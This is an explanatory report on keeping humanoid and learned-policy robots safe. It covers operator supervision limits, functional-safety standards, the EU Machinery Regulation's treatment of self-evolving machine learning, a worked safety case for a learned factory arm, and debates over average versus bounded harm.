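Human supervision works best at close range. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a hand-held pendant that lets a manager halt a Digit 5 immediately, but the manager's reaction time still delays the stop. If someone takes one second to notice the danger and press the button, a robot that moves at 1 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² travels 1.25 m before it stops. For a remote operator, any video or network delay adds to that distance.

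The larger difficulty is attention. A person who watches ten robots in turn sees each one for a tenth of the time, and will probably miss a dangerous movement that lasts a second. People also lose concentration when nothing happens for hours, so supervisors may become less alert as robots become more reliable. Agility and its partner FORT Robotics also plan systems that give the robot information from beyond its own sensors, which could detect someone approaching a blind corner even when no manager is watching.

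One person can answer requests from several robots, as long as each robot can wait safely. Amazon's Vulcan, for example, can hold on to an item until someone is free. The number of robots one person can help depends on how often they ask and how long each problem takes. Habilis-β needed help about 26 times an hour, so if each visit took one minute, two such robots would occupy a person for about 52 minutes of every hour.

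Suppose instead that a robot runs for an average of one hour before it needs help, and that each problem takes an average of two minutes to fix. If both times vary randomly, a standard queueing calculation gives these averages for one helper.

| Robots per helper | Helper's time in use | Wait before help starts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 46 seconds |
| 20 | 62% | 2.5 minutes |
| 30 | 87% | 7 minutes |

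The calculation assumes that robots get into difficulty independently, but robots that share a policy may get into difficulty at the same time. If low sun through a window confuses all 20 at once, the last one waits 38 minutes for help. That wait only delays the work if the robots are holding parcels in a fenced area, but a robot that has stopped in a kitchen with a pan of hot oil may need help much sooner.

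## What standards and safety cases ask for

A company that sells a robot arm has to convince buyers and inspectors that the arm's stops and limits will work when needed. For hand-written software, engineers do this through functional safety, a process that specifies the danger each protective function guards against, how reliable the function must be and how it will be checked. IEC 61508 and ISO 13849, whose permitted failure rates appeared earlier, both describe versions of this process.

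### How engineers assure a written program

Engineers start by listing how the factory arm could hurt someone. It could strike a worker who reaches into the tray, trap a hand against the belt, or drop a part on a foot. They remove the dangers they can, for instance by rounding a sharp edge, and assign safety functions to the rest, such as stopping the arm when someone breaks the light beam.

They then decide how reliable each function must be. ISO 13849 bases this on whether the injury could be permanent, whether people are often exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. A fast arm can cause permanent injury, and workers visit the tray all day. The stop function needs performance level d if workers could usually get out of the way, and e, the highest level, if they couldn't. If the worst outcome were a bruise, level b or c would be enough.

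Next, engineers write requirements for each function and trace each requirement to the design, lines of code and tests that address it. Reviewers can then spot a missing protection when a requirement has no code, and question any code that no requirement calls for.

Testers also measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run. Suppose the program cuts the power if someone breaks the beam or if the force on the gripper exceeds 50 newtons. Two tests, one with the beam broken and one without, run every line and try both outcomes, but they would miss a typing error that set the force limit at 500. A stricter measure requires tests to show that each condition can stop the arm by itself. A tester then has to press on the gripper with, say, 60 newtons, and the arm keeps moving, which reveals the error. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 highly recommends this stricter measure at its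 top level, SIL 4.

### Where a learned policy doesn't fit

Hazard analysis works just as well for a learned policy, because a heavy arm is dangerous whatever controls it. Engineers can also set the required safety levels in the same way. The first difficulty is writing the requirements, because nobody can specify which camera images show a person.

Tracing requirements is even harder, because nobody chose any of a VLA's 3 billion weights to meet a particular requirement. A reviewer cannot tell whether a weight of 0.0132 should be 0.0131.

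Developers can trace requirements to the training data instead. If the arm must avoid gloved hands, they can require 500 demonstrations with gloves and check that the data include them. This helps because gaps in the data cause many failures, but it doesn't establish that the policy will avoid gloved hands.

Code coverage gives almost no information about a neural network. The network's code is mostly a short loop that multiplies and adds, and a single image runs practically all of it. In one of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, a single input can run every line yet produces only one of up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ on/off combinations of the ReLUs. Testers could require each ReLU to be on at least once and off at least once, but two inputs might be enough for that.

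### Standards for robots and for AI

The main standard for industrial robots avoids much of this problem by concentrating on functions such as stops and speed limits, which can work no matter what system chooses the arm's movements. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (ISO 10218-1, 2025) covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the finished installation. Part 1 treats a robot as an incomplete machine because its dangers also depend on the gripper, parts and surroundings that an installer adds. According to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*, the new edition spells out functional-safety requirements that the old one only implied.

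ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers AI inside a safety function, ordinary safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. A learned model that stops a robot arm when it detects a person is AI inside a safety function. A light beam that stops an arm controlled by a vision-language-action (VLA) model is an ordinary safety function guarding AI, so engineers can assure it with established methods.

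TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives information but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC are preparing a more detailed successor, the TS 22440 series. BSI, the British standards body, says the series has the same scope and includes some general material on how security threats can affect safety. The part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

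### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, is law, unlike the standards. It replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. In *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), industry groups warned that people might interpret the new requirements in different ways. According to IBF Solutions, industry representatives asked to delay the AI provisions by at least 24 months. As of late 2026, the January date still stands.

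The EU's AI Act would have applied its rules for high-risk AI directly to machinery, but in July 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that ended this arrangement. The European Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that this leaves workers' protections uncertain for two years. Manufacturers can rely on AI Act standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. EUROGIP (2026), in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, points out that the Regulation's existing safety requirements still apply in full.

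Those requirements treat learned and hand-programmed safety functions differently. Annex I of the Regulation lists higher-risk products. An outside body must always assess the products in Part A, but manufacturers can assess the products in Part B themselves if they follow a suitable official standard.

| Component | Place in the list | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Light beam that detects people | Part B | Manufacturer, if it follows the standard |
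| Written logic unit that stops the arm | Part B | Manufacturer, if it follows the standard |
| Safety function with "self-evolving behaviour" from machine learning | Part A | Outside body |
| Learned policy that moves the arm but provides no safety function | Not listed | Manufacturer |

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". If the term covered only systems that keep learning after sale, a person detector with fixed weights would be exempt from compulsory outside assessment, although its weights are just as hard to trace. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, interprets the term as covering most machine-learning components, because training has already produced the unpredictability that worries regulators. That interpretation fits the purpose of the rule better, but Intertek has a commercial interest in it.

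The last row of the table matters most for VLAs. AI used only for automation or performance isn't high-risk, according to a UK government memorandum in *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy. The UK government expects few machines to meet the high-risk threshold at present. A VLA could therefore run the factory arm without any outside assessment, as long as something else keeps people safe.

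Under the Regulation, its manufacturer would still have to ensure that errors in the control system's logic do not lead to hazardous situations. Systems with self-evolving behaviour must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Nobody can show by inspecting a VLA's weights that it meets these conditions, so in practice the manufacturer needs limits outside the policy. Where relevant, such a machine must also report its planned actions and the reasons for them to its operators, which a policy trained only to output joint positions can't do.

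The Regulation defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that makes new protective measures necessary. Planned monthly retraining seems to fall outside this definition, even though it can change any part of the policy's behaviour. The original risk assessment has to cover foreseeable changes in the machine's behaviour, but it can't include test results for weights that don't exist yet.

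### Robots that have to balance

The Machinery Regulation normally requires a machine to cut the power to its motors after stopping, which would make a standing humanoid fall. But it allows the machine to keep the power on if it monitors and maintains the stopped state. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, existing standards don't cover balancing robots. The standard for driverless trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots doesn't apply in factories.

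The new standard, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), was a committee draft in mid-2026, open to comments from committee members. It covers robots that need active control to stay upright and might fall without power. It applies only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it doesn't cover humanoids sold for use in homes. A separate second part will cover installing such robots.

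*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards were lagging behind the technology. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection that companies will ship around 82,000 humanoids in 2026, up from about 2,500 in 2024. Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026) reports that the Chinese government opened a week of public comment on 3 December about plans for several compulsory standards, including mechanical and electrical safety requirements for humanoids.

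### A safety case for one learned arm

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The best-known standard based on safety cases is UL 4600, which covers autonomous products, mainly vehicles, that run without human supervision. It first appeared in 2020, and its third edition in 2023. UL 4600 requires the developer to choose and defend an acceptable level of risk, rather than setting a maximum accident rate itself. An independent assessor examines the argument.

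Suppose a learned policy controls the factory arm, and workers enter its area about once an hour to clear a dropped part. The figures in this example are invented.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The arm seriously injures someone less than four times in a million hours |
| Operating conditions | Parts under 2 kg, trained staff, one fixed layout, no way in except through the light beams |
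| Hazards | Striking or trapping someone, throwing a part, restarting with someone inside |
| Limits outside the policy | Breaking a beam stops the arm within half a second. A separate controller caps its speed, keeps it in a marked box and lets the gripper open only over the belt or tray. The restart button is outside the beams |
| Test evidence | Failure data and design checks showing that the beam stop and the separate controller each reach level d, plus stopping times measured at full speed with a 2 kg part |
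| Monitoring in use | A daily beam test, and a log of entries, near misses and blocked commands |
| Withdrawal | A failed beam test, a stop that takes too long, any movement outside the box, anyone inside while the arm is moving, or ten blocked commands in a day |

In the half second it takes to stop the arm, someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 m. They can also reach about 0.85 m ahead, so the beams need to be roughly 1.7 m from the furthest point the arm can reach.

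Whether ten blocked commands in a day is a suitable trigger depends on how often the policy's commands are usually blocked. If the separate controller randomly blocks an average of two commands a day, chance alone would produce ten or more in a day only about once in 59 years. A day with ten therefore almost certainly means something has changed, such as the lighting or the parts. UL 4600 calls such a measure a safety performance indicator, because crossing its threshold shows that part of the safety case may no longer be true.

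The restart is the weakest part of the safety case. At level d, the beam stop and the separate controller may each fail dangerously up to once in a million hours. Together they could account for two of the four serious injuries per million hours that the claim allows, which leaves two for everything else. With one restart an hour, a worker may restart the arm onto someone no more than once in 500,000 restarts if the claim is to hold. The case has no evidence for that figure, and a person who glances into the same area all day could easily miss a colleague more often than that. A pressure mat that blocks the restart while someone is standing inside would strengthen the case far more than a better policy.

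The policy's success rate doesn't appear in the table, so the company can retrain the policy without repeating the safety tests. But the success rate still affects safety indirectly. If new weights make the arm drop three times as many parts, workers enter three times as often, and the number of risky restarts triples.

The argument becomes much weaker if the company removes the beams and uses a trained network to detect people. Suppose the network detects a person in all of 30,000 independent trials. The upper bound on its miss rate is then one in 10,000, so with 50 approaches an hour, it could miss someone as often as once every 200 hours. Not every miss would injure someone, but to show that the network misses fewer than one person in a million hours, the company would need 150 million trials without a miss.

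Safety cases have also failed for reasons unrelated to machine learning. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that a long service record meant the aircraft was already safe. The makers of a robot with a 99.9% success rate could easily assume the same of their robot.

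### Average harm or bounded harm

People disagree about how safe a learned robot has to be before it works among them. One view is that it should do less harm on average than the person or program it replaces. Kalra and Groves made this case for driverless cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them earlier saved more lives in nearly every scenario, and hundreds of thousands in some, so anyone who prefers to wait has to justify the extra deaths.

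Critics of this test agree that a robot should reduce harm, but they also want a limit on the worst harm it can do, faults that people can explain, and no harm to people who would otherwise have been safe. Philip Koopman, the engineer who led the drafting of UL 4600, has argued that lower average harm doesn't excuse negligent driving or shifting risk onto vulnerable people such as pedestrians.

The argument for a bound is that an average does not show the risk of a rare disaster. Suppose one fleet of robots injures ten people every year, while another injures nobody unless a shared fault occurs, which has a 1% chance of happening each year and would injure 1,000. Both fleets average ten injuries a year, but the second has an 82% chance of causing no injuries in its first 20 years, so its record could easily fail to reveal the risk.

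Supporters of the average test can reply that human drivers don't meet this condition either, since any car moving at speed can kill. This is a good reply for cars, which can't do their job at a harmless speed. It is much weaker for a factory arm, because a speed cap and a row of light beams cost little and keep most of the benefit.

Ståhl and Romani give an example of why faults should be explainable. A forklift's AI braking system fails to recognise a worker who steps out from behind boxes, and no record shows the driver or a safety representative whether the sensors or the training data caused the failure. Without a known cause, the driver may get the blame, and nobody knows whether other forklifts have the same fault.

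An explanation can't undo an injury, though, and people often can't explain their own mistakes accurately. If the forklift had saved its camera images and software version, engineers could at least replay the failure and test a correction. The Machinery Regulation will require machines with self-evolving behaviour to record data on safety-related decisions and keep them for a year. The data are only for showing a national authority that the machine complies, so this rule gives the driver no right to see them.

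The demand for no new victims is the hardest to defend in its strict form. According to the US road safety regulator, frontal air bags had saved about 50,000 lives by 2017, but between 1990 and 2008 they killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes, many of them children. A strict rule would have kept air bags out of cars. But the average alone gave manufacturers little reason to act on those deaths, because 290 is small compared with 50,000. Public concern about the children led to weaker and better-controlled air bags, and the deaths fell sharply. A more workable rule would require manufacturers to look for new kinds of victim and reduce the risk to them, even when total deaths are falling.

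### Publishing evidence from use

Either test needs information that companies rarely publish. In *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, Ando proposes that robotics papers include a deployment-evidence card listing the number of trials, the length of the test, the number and type of human interventions, the safety monitor and fallback used, and the conditions left untested. Researchers could write "not measured" where they had no data. A card for the Mercedes-Benz pilot, for example, would show the number of attempts next to the 96%.

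Ando also proposes that good task performance should never compensate for poor safety. In a simple version of this rule, a robot gets an overall score only if it meets the minimum in each critical area: safety, security, governance, updates, and recognising when it is outside its intended conditions. Suppose a robot scores 0.99 for task performance, 0.90 for reliability and 0.40 for safety, where the minimum is 0.80. The rule blocks it from use, even though its average is 0.76. Ando leaves the minimums to each industry, so the proposal doesn't yet settle how much evidence is enough.

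Under the proposal, developers would also retest the robot after each change to its model, instructions, map or safety monitor, to check whether it is as capable, fast and safe as before. They would report how well it copes with a new site, a lost network connection or a blocked route.

Koetsier (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that Erikk Cass of the company iMerit similarly wants robot makers to show how they collect failures and learn from them. Cass thinks humanoids are about a decade behind driverless cars in the systems needed to do this.

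Nobody knows yet whether such reporting would identify safer robots. Ando suggests testing this by collecting the evidence at the start of a pilot, then counting interventions and serious failures per hour of operation. If robots with better scores don't have lower rates, the scoring has to change.
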